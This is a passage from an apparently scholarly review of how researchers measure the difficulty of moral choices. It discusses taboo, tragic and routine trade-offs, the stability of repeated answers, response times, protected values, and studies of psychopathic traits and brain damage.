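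One controversial pair shows the difference between disagreement and indecision. Participants' choices split 53 to 47 per cent between the two patients, yet average stability was 86 per cent. Most participants usually gave the same answer when the pair was repeated, so the near-even split arose mainly because different people favoured different patients.

The lowest possible stability is 50 per cent, but a person who answered by tossing a coin would usually score higher, because chance seldom produces an exact tie. Such a person would score about 59 per cent on average if asked the same question 20 times, and 75 per cent if asked twice. An experimenter who asks a question only twice will therefore struggle to distinguish indecision from a firm preference with an occasional lapse.

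Boerstler and colleagues report that difficulty was associated with instability, but they inferred difficulty from participants' answers rather than asking participants to rate it. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up a priority score for each patient, and called a choice difficult if the two scores were close. For the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. This correlation is partly circular because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the estimated scores for those patients will tend to be close.

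A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not recur. It studied 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Closer choices were again less stable. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, and was lowest for pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

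These findings link instability to how close a choice is, which can differ from how hard it feels. Clara's two projects would have nearly equal scores, so her choice would count as difficult under this method even if she found it easy. To learn whether felt difficulty predicts changes of mind, researchers would have to collect difficulty ratings in one session and repeat the choices in later ones.

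People also change their answers for reasons other than indecision. Boerstler and colleagues had participants confirm each choice in their larger study, and people went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so accidental choices are unlikely to explain much. But Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features over time, which may reflect either fatigue or a considered change of view. Undecided people can also give stable answers. Someone who always favours the patient with more children, just to have a rule, will look settled. With a memorable story such as the flooded village, respondents may repeat what they said last time.

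### Response time

Hanselmann and Tanner suggest reaction times as a further measure of difficulty. The kidney studies offer some support, since for each controversial pair in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one pair, departures took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual answers took 9.1 seconds.

A slow answer is hard to interpret, however. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) lists conflict, difficulty, strength of preference and the amount of thought as possible influences on response time. Reading speed is another, and it matters more for a paragraph about a village budget than for a short table of patients' details. Researchers can reduce the effect of reading speed by starting the clock on a final page that contains only the choice. That would not work with the question order in Hanselmann and Tanner's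 second experiment, where respondents rated their feelings and the difficulty before choosing, and so might already have decided before reaching the last page.

### Reasons for being undecided

Even when several measures agree that a person is undecided, the reason may be unclear. McElfresh and colleagues' Min-δ rule covers the simplest case, in which the options are nearly equal. They associate the rule with an article by the philosopher Ruth Chang, but she was describing something different.

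Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, but neither seems more creative overall, and they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, and few people would feel sure of that. Some philosophers conclude that there is a correct ranking we do not know, others think the two cannot be compared, and others think "more creative" is too vague for the question to have an answer. Chang proposes that the two are comparable but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

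To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a very bad sculptor who is obviously less creative than Mozart, and improves him in small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level. She argues that no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics reject this principle, and philosophers still dispute whether parity exists.

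An experimenter can use the small improvement without settling that dispute. Suppose a respondent tosses a coin to choose between a project for safety at work and one for environmental protection. The experimenter then adds a modest benefit to the safety project, such as a better canteen. If the respondent had thought the projects almost equal, the canteen should lead her to choose the safety project. If she regards them as on a par, she should still want to toss the coin.

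The improvement must be large enough to matter to the respondent. People who toss a coin between patients who have three and four drinks a week also ignore a small advantage, probably because they think one drink is too trivial to decide who lives. Parity cannot be the reason, because the patients are otherwise identical. A researcher should therefore check that respondents would choose the safety project with the canteen over the same project without it. The test also cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, since a small improvement would leave the respondent undecided in either case.

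According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers apply the related word "incommensurable" when we can rank two things but cannot say how much better one is, while others reserve it for things we cannot rank at all. A taboo trade-off fits the weaker sense, because a manager may be unable to express safety in terms of profit but have no doubt that safety comes first. A tragic trade-off may fit the stronger sense.

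Other people are undecided because they lack information. The village president may have firm values but not know how likely another flood is. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports that ordinary people's moral uncertainty has two dimensions that closely match philosophers' distinction between doubts about facts and doubts about values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, conducted 20 interviews about kidney patients. Six people expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more details about the patients might change their minds. Researchers can test whether missing information is the cause by supplying the facts and repeating the question. If the respondent then settles on an option, her values probably weren't the reason she was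 undecided.

Finally, a person may know which option is better but be unwilling to choose it. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people did not want to "play god" and preferred someone or something else to take responsibility. Others may think flipping a coin is the fairest way to choose between two people in need. Researchers could ask respondents what an independent committee ought to do. Someone who only wanted to avoid responsibility should be able to name the better option, while someone who thinks a coin flip is fairest should recommend it to the committee too.

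The table matches each measure with what it can detect and what it may miss or confuse.

| Measure | Can detect | May miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Single difficulty rating | How hard the choice felt | Whether the person has a settled preference |
| Five-item difficulty scale | Difficulty and doubt combined | Which of the two raised the score |
| Negative emotion scale | Distress about the choice | Upsetting choices that are easy and upsetting choices that are hard |
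| Seven-point choice scale | Direction and strength of a person's preference | Conflict, indifference and refusal at the midpoint |
| Coin-toss option | Reluctance to pick either option | Near-equality, parity, fairness and avoidance of responsibility |
| Repeated choices | Preferences that vary between occasions | Indecision, carelessness and a real change of view |
| Response time | Slow choices, which may involve conflict | Difficulty, careful thought and slow reading |
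| Small improvement to one option | Indecision due to near-equal value | Parity and incomparability |
| Supplying missing facts | Indecision due to lack of information | Facts the researcher did not think to supply |
| Asking what a committee should do | Unwillingness to choose personally | Parity, near-equality and a belief that tossing a coin is fair |

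## What the experiments with people found

Both of Hanselmann and Tanner's experiments produced the predicted order of difficulty, with taboo trade-offs easiest, routine ones in the middle and tragic ones hardest. The evidence that tragic trade-offs are hardest is strong. There is much weaker evidence that taboo trade-offs are easier than routine ones, and a later study in Iran did not find this difference.

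### Difficulty and distress

One of the 84 students in the first experiment had missing data, so the results cover 83 people. In the second, the researchers lost 37 of the 260 answers from 130 students to data-transfer failures, leaving 223.

| Average rating | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1 to 7) | 2.34 | 2.89 | 5.25 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1 to 7) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |
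| Negative emotion, first experiment (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.75 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.86 | 2.74 |

The differences in difficulty were all statistically significant in both experiments, as were the differences in negative emotion in the first. In the second, tragic choices were clearly the most upsetting, but the difference in negative emotion between taboo and routine choices was not significant (p = 0.326).

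On average, participants found taboo choices more upsetting than routine ones but easier to make, which suggests that distress is not what makes a decision hard.

Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that the emotion alerts people to something that needs protecting, and that the sacred value then settles the choice. They tested neither step, since they did not manipulate people's feelings or time their answers.

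Taboo choices were easier than routine ones by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments, judging by the standard deviations for each scenario. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen taboo answer would show less difficulty than a randomly chosen routine answer only about six times in ten. Tragic choices were harder than routine ones by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. Some of that drop may come from the change of difficulty scale. The first experiment may also have exaggerated the contrast because its respondents saw all three types of choice and could rate each against the others.

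### The results for each scenario

The averages above combine two taboo scenarios and two tragic ones. Separating them gives a less tidy picture.

| Scenario | Difficulty, first experiment | Emotion, first experiment | Difficulty, second experiment | Emotion, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, flood | 1.83 | 2.58 | 3.51 | 2.07 |
| Taboo, safety | 2.85 | 3.98 | 2.71 | 2.06 |
| Routine, job offer | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 1.86 |
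| Tragic, flood | 4.98 | 4.37 | 4.26 | 2.36 |
| Tragic, safety | 5.52 | 5.13 | 5.01 | 3.11 |

In each experiment, one taboo scenario accounts for most of the difference in difficulty between taboo and routine choices. In the first, participants rated the flood scenario 1.06 points easier than the job offer, but the safety scenario only 0.04 points easier. In the second, participants rated the safety scenario 1.06 points easier and the flood scenario 0.26 points easier.

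The rewritten scenarios may explain part of this reversal. In the first experiment, the village was planning a facelift for its square. In the second, respondents read that damaged paving and unauthorized parking had left the square in a pitiful condition, which gave them a better reason to spend money on it. The difference in moral relevance between the two flood options shrank from 1.63 to 1.25 points, while the difference between the two safety options grew from 1.84 to 2.85. The safety scenario therefore had the wider difference in the second experiment and was also the easier one, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not account for the first experiment, where the difference was only slightly wider for safety and respondents found the safety scenario harder by a full point. Perhaps some respondents playing the chief executive felt they owed the owners a profit.

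The finding that taboo choices are both more upsetting and easier also depends on combining scenarios. In the first experiment, the flood scenario was easier than the job offer but slightly less upsetting. The safety scenario was more upsetting but no easier. Neither showed both effects. In the second experiment both taboo scenarios were easier and a little more upsetting than the job offer, but the difference in emotion was the one that could be due to chance. (The published tables give only one average for the job offer in each experiment, so we can't compare each taboo scenario with the job ratings of the same respondents.)

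The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that people can find two choices similarly distressing but not similarly difficult. Half the respondents in the first experiment received safety as their taboo scenario and flood protection as their tragic one. They found the two almost equally upsetting, with averages of 3.98 and 4.37. But they rated the difficulty of the taboo choice at 2.85 and of the tragic choice at 4.98, a difference that distress ratings alone would mostly have missed.

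The results for tragic trade-offs are much more reliable. Comparing the taboo and tragic versions of each topic avoids any peculiarity of the job offer. Respondents rated the tragic version harder all four times, by 3.15 and 0.75 points for flood protection and by 2.67 and 2.30 for safety. The 0.75 comes from the second experiment, where each version of the flood scenario had only about 37 answers, so chance could explain it. Respondents in that experiment also gave flood protection fairly modest scores for moral relevance, which would weaken any conflict involving it.

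### What respondents chose

The choices help explain why some scenarios were harder. Low numbers on the seven-point choice scale mean that participants favoured the first option, which was flood protection, safety or the higher salary.

We can use the standard deviation (SD) to estimate how strongly individual respondents leaned, which the average alone can hide. The formula

√[SD² + (average − 4)²]

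gives the typical distance of one person's answer from the midpoint, whichever way that person leaned. It equals 0 if everyone answers 4, and 3 if everyone answers 1 or 7. For the choice between safety and environmental protection in the second experiment, it gives √(2.07² + 0.07²), or 2.07.

| Scenario | Average choice (SD), first experiment | Typical distance from 4 | Average choice (SD), second experiment | Typical distance from 4 |
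|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, flood | 1.26 (0.59) | 2.80 | 1.67 (0.71) | 2.44 |
| Taboo, safety | 1.59 (0.87) | 2.56 | 2.08 (1.77) | 2.61 |
| Routine, job offer | 5.27 (1.87) | 2.26 | 2.74 (1.64) | 2.07 |
| Tragic, flood | 3.71 (1.71) | 1.73 | 3.96 (1.95) | 1.95 |
| Tragic, safety | 2.79 (1.35) | 1.81 | 3.93 (2.07) | 2.07 |

In the taboo scenarios, most respondents firmly chose the option that upheld the sacred value. They were not unanimous about safety in the second experiment. The standard deviation of 1.77 is possible only if some people answered 5 or more, so those people either preferred the extra production or misread the scale. This was still the easiest scenario in that experiment, so a group can find a choice easy even when its members disagree about it.

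When choosing between jobs in the first experiment, respondents clearly leaned towards ten more days of holiday over an extra 20,000 francs a year, which fits the unexpectedly high moral relevance they gave to the holiday. In the second experiment, they clearly leaned towards the better salary over the shorter journey.

In both tragic scenarios of the second experiment, the typical answer was about two points from the midpoint, so the averages were near the midpoint mainly because respondents disagreed with each other.

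People may simply have found close choices harder, which would also explain the difficulty ratings. In the first experiment, respondents leaned most strongly towards one option in the taboo scenarios, less strongly in the job scenario and least strongly in the tragic ones. The scenarios fall in the same order from easiest to hardest.

One comparison in the second experiment counts against this explanation for tragic trade-offs. Respondents leaned as strongly when choosing between safety and environmental protection as when choosing between jobs, with a typical distance of 2.07 in both cases. But they rated the tragic choice as more difficult, at 5.01 compared with 3.77 for the job choice. Something other than closeness seems to have made the tragic choice harder, and the loss of a sacred value is an obvious candidate. But the two scenarios also differ in topic, so this evidence is suggestive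 at best.

No similar comparison exists for taboo trade-offs, because respondents always leaned more strongly toward one option in those than in the job scenario. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether taboo choices were easier because they involved a sacred value or because one option was much more attractive than the other.

### Limits of the samples and the analysis

All the respondents were students at one Swiss university. About three-quarters of the first sample and 70 per cent of the second were women, and the average ages were 25 and 24. Probably few of them had run a company or a local authority, so their ratings reflect how hard they imagined such a decision would be. An official who had faced many tragic choices might find them easier, or might find them harder after seeing the consequences.

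The scenarios also provoked only mild feelings. In the second experiment, even tragic choices averaged 2.74 on a five-point scale of negative emotion, below the midpoint of 3. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest the scenarios may not have been vivid enough, and note that other researchers had found considerably stronger emotions about taboo issues. If so, the difference in negative emotion between taboo and routine choices may be larger than they measured. We can't assume the same about the difference in difficulty, because strong emotion might make a person surer of a taboo choice or reluctant to decide at all.

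The statistical tests also don't account for variation between scenarios. The two taboo scenarios in the first experiment differed by a full point, so this variation could easily matter more than the choice of respondents.

In the second experiment, Hanselmann and Tanner also mistakenly analysed the 223 answers as if 223 different people had given them, when most students had given two. This may have made the results look less certain than they are. Such a mistake often does the opposite, because two answers from one person tell us less than answers from two people, but here each student's two answers were about different types of trade-off. If some students rate everything as hard, they raise the averages for both types, and the effect partly cancels out when we compare them. An analysis that paired each student's answers would then have given a smaller margin of error, unless one answer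 pushed the other in the opposite direction, for instance because a tragic choice made the next scenario seem trivial.

### Proposals that were bad but easy to judge

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin used many more scenarios in *What's bad is easy*. In their first experiment, 248 people recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon each read 11 of 22 proposals. Eighteen of the proposals were potentially taboo. In one, a car company decides against a recall because the repairs would cost too much for the number of lives saved. The other four were versions of taboo proposals with the offensive part removed. For example, an insurer that charged black customers more than white ones became one that charged smokers more than non-smokers.

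Respondents said how strongly they disapproved of a proposal and how far they agreed with possible reasons for disapproving. Those who didn't already feel positive about it were also asked for the smallest saving, for example in taxes or prices, that would make them approve. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin counted an answer as a protest if someone refused on principle to name a price, wrote zero or demanded an absurd sum. Protests made up 46 per cent of answers to the potentially taboo proposals, compared with 12 per cent for the neutral ones. Many respondents were therefore treating the values as sacred in the sense relevant here.

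A factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, sorted the reasons into two groups. One was emotional and included anger, disgust and distrust. The other concerned difficulty in judging the proposal and included conflict between its good and bad parts, too little information and not feeling competent to decide. The proposals that aroused the strongest emotions tended to be the easiest to judge.

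Disapproval showed a similar pattern. Among the 13 proposals that people disapproved of more than average, disapproval and difficulty correlated at −0.80, so the most disapproved proposals tended to be the easiest. Among the other nine, the correlation was +0.82, so the most acceptable proposals tended to be easy too. Proposals in the middle tended to be hardest. One of these was a plan to log old trees in a national park because organisms in their roots might lead to drugs for multiple sclerosis. Anyone who holds both nature and health sacred would see that plan as a tragic trade-off.

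These results support the idea that a repugnant proposal needs little thought. They don't show that it needs less thought than an ordinary one, because the neutral proposals were easy too. Difficulty seems to have depended largely on whether the answer was obvious, which is also the alternative explanation for the Zurich results. Respondents also approved or disapproved of a single proposal instead of choosing between two projects, and Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin inferred difficulty from the reasons people accepted.

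The direction of causation is also uncertain. Respondents who reacted emotionally and found the proposals easy to judge disapproved especially strongly. Disgust may have made further thought seem unnecessary, or people who thought further may have become less disgusted. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin see some support for the first explanation in the fact that the worst proposals were among the easiest to judge, but these correlations can't rule out the second.

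### Conflict, confidence and brain activity

In *Taboo or tragic*, the psychologists David Mandel and Oshin Vartanian gave some participants taboo trade-offs and others tragic ones. They argued that only the taboo trade-offs offer a "moral escape route", because one of the options violates no moral principle. Those given tragic trade-offs reported more moral conflict and less confidence in their choices.

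Mandel and Vartanian also found that conflict mediated the effect of trade-off type on confidence. In a mediation analysis, researchers check whether the effect of one variable on another shrinks once they account for a third that might link them. The result fits a sequence in which a tragic trade-off creates conflict and the conflict lowers confidence. But Mandel and Vartanian varied only the type of trade-off. People who felt unsure for some other reason might also have reported more conflict, and the analysis would look much the same.

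Their finding confirms that tragic choices leave people less sure than taboo ones do. Because the comparison does not include routine choices, it cannot show whether taboo trade-offs are unusually easy.

Duc, Hanselmann and colleagues (2013), in *Sacred values*, looked for signs of these differences in the brain. They had people make taboo, tragic and routine choices during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and compared the scans with psychological measures from the same two groups of participants. Such scans can help show whether the three types of choice involve different mental processes, but they are a poor substitute for asking people how hard a choice was, because the same brain region can be active for many reasons. Because Hanselmann and Tanner were both on the team, the experiment extends their earlier work but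 does not check it independently.

Some evidence also suggests that people respond faster when a sacred value is involved. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They took 4.72 seconds on average for values they held sacred and 5.49 seconds for others, although the sacred values aroused more anger. Several brain regions were less active for sacred values, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists often associate with deliberate reasoning.

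The combination of greater anger and faster answers resembles the pattern proposed for taboo trade-offs. However, these participants rated one value at a time and did not have to give anything up. Their ratings for sacred values averaged 6.61 out of 7, and people may choose an answer at the end of a scale faster than one in the middle, whatever the question.

### The Guilan study and the question of replication

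No one seems to have published a direct replication, which would give the original scenarios and questions to new respondents, preferably under an independent team. *The study of the influence of sacred ethical values on decision making* (Ramezanian, Sadeghi and Pourjahani, 2011) comes closest. It surveyed 288 humanities students at the University of Guilan in Iran, using a questionnaire with a taboo, a tragic and a routine trade-off, and measured both difficulty and negative emotion.

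As in Zurich, the students found the tragic trade-off harder and more upsetting than the other two. But they did not find the taboo trade-off easier than the routine one. In some cases women gave higher ratings than men for difficulty and negative emotion. Most respondents in the Zurich samples were women, which could have raised the ratings there. It would change the order of difficulty, though, only if the gap between women and men varied with the type of trade-off.

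A small sample is unlikely to explain why Ramezanian and colleagues did not find the taboo effect. If all 288 students answered all three trade-offs, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations should have been easy to detect. Other possible reasons are that the students did not regard the supposedly sacred value as sacred, that the routine choice had an obvious answer, or that the Zurich result came from the particular scenarios used there. The last is plausible given how much the Zurich result depended on one taboo scenario at a time.

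In all of these studies, people found a choice harder when it set two moral values against each other. This held in Switzerland and Iran, with several kinds of dilemma, and whether researchers asked about difficulty, conflict or confidence. Two experiments by one team support the claim that a choice is easier when it involves a single sacred value than when it involves none, but the effect was modest in each, and the evidence from Guilan is against the claim.

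A replication that showed each type of trade-off to a different group of people would need about 100 respondents per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. It would also need several scenarios of each type.

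## What a difficulty pattern shows about a person

The results from Zurich and Guilan are averages for groups of students. To judge whether one person is morally sensitive, a researcher needs a score for that person, and a single difficulty rating isn't enough. A sensitive person should find taboo choices easy and tragic ones hard, but someone may also rate a taboo choice at 2 because he prefers safety, or a tragic choice at 6 because he finds every decision hard. The researcher therefore has to look at how a person's ratings change from one type of choice to the other.

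### Two contrast scores

Two subtractions describe the pattern. The tragic-minus-taboo contrast is a person's difficulty rating for tragic trade-offs minus her rating for taboo ones. It measures how much harder a choice becomes when the second option also upholds a sacred value. The tragic-minus-routine contrast measures how much harder a choice is when both options uphold a sacred value than when neither does. Hanselmann and Tanner's averages give these group contrasts:

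| | Tragic minus taboo | Tragic minus routine |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| Second experiment | 1.53 | 0.87 |

Subtracting the second contrast from the first shows that taboo choices were 0.55 points easier than routine ones in the first experiment and 0.66 points easier in the second.

Suppose Dora and Emil each rate three choices: safety or extra production, one job or another, and safety or pollution control.

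| | Taboo | Routine | Tragic | Average | Tragic minus taboo | Tragic minus routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Emil | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |

Dora and Emil find the dilemmas equally difficult on average. Dora thinks nobody should trade safety for output, takes some time to decide about the jobs, and is torn in the tragic scenario, where safety competes with the environment. Emil thinks only about money. Extra production would bring in revenue, but safer machines would mean fewer lost working days, and he struggles to work out which would earn more. Cleaning up pollution would earn nothing, so he picks safety at once in the tragic scenario.

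A researcher needs both contrasts. Someone who rated every choice involving injuries or pollution 6 for difficulty and the job offer 2 would have a tragic-minus-routine contrast of 4, twice Dora's. But his tragic-minus-taboo contrast would be 0, because he found choices with one sacred value at stake as hard as choices between two.

Contrasts also cancel out a general habit of giving high or low ratings, but they are less precise than the ratings themselves because each one combines the random error in two answers. If a person's answers are typically off by one point, the difference between two of them is typically off by about 1.4 points, which is more than the average tragic-minus-routine contrast in the second experiment. Using four scenarios of each type would reduce this error to about 0.7 points. The second experiment was also unsuited to scoring individuals because each student saw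 only two of the three types of choice.

A sensitive person can also have a low contrast. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane distinguish epistemic difficulty (not knowing what one should do) from psychological difficulty (the distress of doing it). They describe a soldier who must leave injured civilians to die because helping them would endanger his comrades and break his orders. He may be sure he is right and still find it terrible. He could reasonably rate the decision's difficulty as 2 or 7. He would probably score low on Hanselmann and Tanner's five-item scale, because it is mostly about certainty, ambivalence and time.

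There is some evidence that difficulty reflects a person's own values, as the contrasts assume. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite an experiment by Krosch and colleagues, who asked people which values would guide them in a dilemma. The more a person endorsed values that favoured the option she rejected, the harder she found the choice and the more she expected to worry that she had made a mistake. But we would see the same result if people simply weighed all their values against each other, since support for the rejected option makes a choice closer.

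### One-sided choices with nothing moral at stake

Any choice, moral or not, is easy when one option is clearly better. That alone could explain why Hanselmann and Tanner's respondents found the taboo scenarios easier than the job offer, where the options were more evenly matched.

A one-sided choice can be as easy as a taboo one without involving a sacred value. In *Valence of emotions and moral decision-making* (Carmona-Perera, Martí-García and colleagues, 2013), 95 healthy adults rated the difficulty of eight non-moral and 24 moral dilemmas from 1 to 10. One non-moral dilemma was whether to travel by train or by bus when they had to arrive on time. Participants took the efficient option in 97 per cent of the non-moral cases and rated their difficulty at 1.58 on average, 6 per cent of the way up the scale. The taboo average in Hanselmann and Tanner's first experiment was 2.34 out of 7,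 or 22 per cent of the way up. This comparison is rough because the people and questions were different.

The moral dilemmas were harder, averaging 4.08. The less personal ones averaged 3.48 for difficulty, and participants accepted the harmful action 89 per cent of the time. The more personal ones, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, averaged 4.69, and participants accepted the harmful action only 29 per cent of the time. The majority therefore shrank as difficulty rose, from 97 per cent in the non-moral dilemmas to 89 per cent in the less personal moral ones and 71 per cent in the more personal ones. This would be expected if difficulty depended only on how one-sided a choice was. But difficulty more than doubled between the non-moral dilemmas and the less personal moral ones, while the majority shrank by only eight percentage points, so moral content may have added to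 the difficulty.

To test whether the sacred value helps make the flood protection choice easy, researchers need a control choice in which neither option has moral value and one is clearly better. They could use a choice between a well-paid job and a worse-paid one with an extra day of holiday, adjusting the lower salary in a pilot study until people favoured the better-paid job as strongly as they favour flood protection. If people still found the flood protection choice easier, the sacred value would probably be contributing.

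This control is weak when people already rate the job choice close to 1, because they can hardly rate flood protection any lower. To get around this, researchers could keep the flood protection the same and make the taboo choice less one-sided by raising what the village gives up, from a facelift for the square to a large and lasting cut in local taxes. Someone who holds flood protection sacred should find every version easy, because no tax cut could compensate for losing it. Someone who weighs the two should find the choice harder as the tax cut grows, at least until it is large enough to outweigh the protection.

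One-sidedness is less of a problem for the tragic-minus-routine contrast. In the second experiment, respondents disagreed about whether to choose safety or the environment, so their average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale. But individual answers were typically as far from the midpoint as those for the job offer, and respondents still found the choice between safety and the environment harder.

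### Values that give way when challenged

Many people would probably find the choice harder as the tax cut grew, even if they had called flood protection sacred. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on whether people hold such values as firmly as they claim.

In one study, participants said whether harms such as causing the extinction of fish species could ever be acceptable. For half of the harms, some participants then had to try to think of a benefit that would justify each one. The share of these harms that they called unacceptable whatever the benefits fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share for the other half barely changed.

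In another study, 49 people played an official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant. For each combination of harm and benefit, they first rated how likely they were to approve the wheat at various probabilities, then answered a general question about whether it was acceptable. Sometimes they answered that it was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not even then. In 43 per cent of these cases, they had already approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5 per cent they had approved it when the chance of harm was one in ten. Someone who considered the harm infinitely bad should have rejected even a tiny chance of it.

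A third experiment tested tragic trade-offs without using the term. Fifty-two people imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, people gave one of them priority in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent when neither did. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they did not call either cut morally wrong. Baron and Leshner did not ask how difficult the choices were, so people may have found them painful but permissible. When protected values were involved, participants were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23 per cent, compared with 12), and someone who doubts that a conflict is real may not find the choice very hard.

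Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Most of the values that people had to challenge survived, so some were more robust than this suggests. But a large contrast does not prove that a person treats any value as absolute, since she may just give safety a very great weight. This possibility undermines the explanation that taboo choices are easy because of a rule against trade-offs. It matters less for measuring sensitivity, because someone who gives safety great weight is still responding to it.

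Baron and Leshner also found that question order affected people's answers, which bears on the 2008 experiments. In their last experiment, participants accepted risks to protected values 36 per cent of the time if they judged the risks first, but only 18 per cent if they first answered general questions about their values. Perhaps people tried to live up to what they had just said. Similarly, a person who has just declared safety inviolable on the Sacred Values Measure may feel that she ought to find the choice between safety and profit easy.

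### Reporting the difficulty that others approve of

Respondents may also want to look good to other people. Tetlock and colleagues found that observers were more outraged at Robert, the hospital manager, if he found the taboo choice hard or the tragic choice easy. In the taboo version, outrage on the seven-point scale averaged 1.51 when he quickly decided to save Johnny, which most people thought was right, and 3.43 when he made the same decision after long thought. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, observers cared little which boy he saved. Their willingness to see him punished or dismissed, or to end a friendship with him, followed a similar pattern.

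Robert always decided either easily and quickly or with difficulty and after much thought, so observers may have been reacting to the time he took rather than to how hard he found the decision. This hardly matters for a respondent who wants to make a good impression, since a high difficulty rating implies that she needed time to think.

Hanselmann and Tanner describe their findings as complementary to these, because people found choices easy or hard in the way that observers approve of. But we would expect the same agreement if the students had known what a decent person would say. The contrasts were larger in the first experiment, where students filled in paper questionnaires in groups of up to five, than in the second, which was online. Having other people in the room may have encouraged approved answers, but the difficulty scale and the scenarios also differed between the experiments.

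A researcher could test whether the wish for approval affects difficulty ratings by telling a random half of the respondents that they will have to explain their ratings to a group. If the contrasts in their ratings were larger than those of respondents who answered in private, part of the pattern would be due to the wish for approval.

If approval did turn out to matter, the contrasts would still carry some information, because a respondent who gives the approved ratings has to know which choices other people consider taboo and which tragic. She has recognized what is morally at stake, although she may feel no conflict about it.

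### Values that the scenario points out

Hanselmann and Tanner's scenarios make the moral issues easy to see. Safety at work, for example, is listed on the chief executive's agenda, and respondents are then asked whether it involves inviolable values. A large contrast can therefore show that a person responds to moral values once they are pointed out, but not that she would have noticed them herself. Even the Ford coordinator who voted against recalling the Pinto might have done well on this test. To test whether people notice moral values unprompted, the scenarios would have to hide the moral facts among other details.

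The protocol could therefore miss people who have trouble noticing moral issues. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) discusses earlier research on people with strong psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy and remorse. These people do about as well as others on a task when told to take someone else's perspective, but considerably worse when not told to.

### Psychopathic traits and brain damage

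If the contrasts measure moral sensitivity, they should be smaller in people who respond weakly to harm done to others. Two such groups are people with strong psychopathic traits and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion. No one seems to have tested either group with the 2008 protocol, and most studies of these groups measure choices rather than difficulty.

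Hauser and colleagues collected difficulty ratings from 60 male offenders in German prisons and forensic hospitals, half of whom scored high for psychopathy. The men used a scale from 0 to 7 to rate 22 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. But Hauser and colleagues used the ratings only to identify and exclude the seven dilemmas that the men found very easy. They fitted 17 statistical models relating psychopathy to the men's other answers, none with difficulty as an outcome. They could have subtracted each man's average rating for the seven easy dilemmas from his average for the other 15 to get something like a contrast score, then compared it with his psychopathy score.

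They did analyse how pleasant and how arousing the men found their decisions, but neither was significantly correlated with the total psychopathy score. With 60 people, though, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.35 or more. Also contrary to expectation, men who scored high for shallow emotion and lack of remorse were less willing to sacrifice one person for several, once the analysis accounted for their other psychopathic traits.

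Other studies leave the same gap. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with stronger psychopathic traits more often said they would sacrifice someone, but were no more likely to call it acceptable. These students may have felt little conflict, or may have felt it and chosen the sacrifice anyway. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits and Utilitarian Moral Decision Making* also found that people with stronger traits were more willing to make such sacrifices, but weak bodily signals of emotion did not account for the link. *Meanness trumps language* covers both difficulty ratings and psychopathic traits. People took longer over dilemmas they rated as harder. Those who scored high for boldness, one of the traits, answered vivid dilemmas faster, but this does not establish that they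 found those dilemmas easier.

The evidence from brain damage is more consistent but also indirect. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with ventromedial damage usually respond normally to moral dilemmas unless they would have to cause serious bodily harm with their own hands. In those cases they choose the sacrifice more often than other people, decide faster and show weaker skin conductance responses, which are small changes in sweating that accompany emotion.

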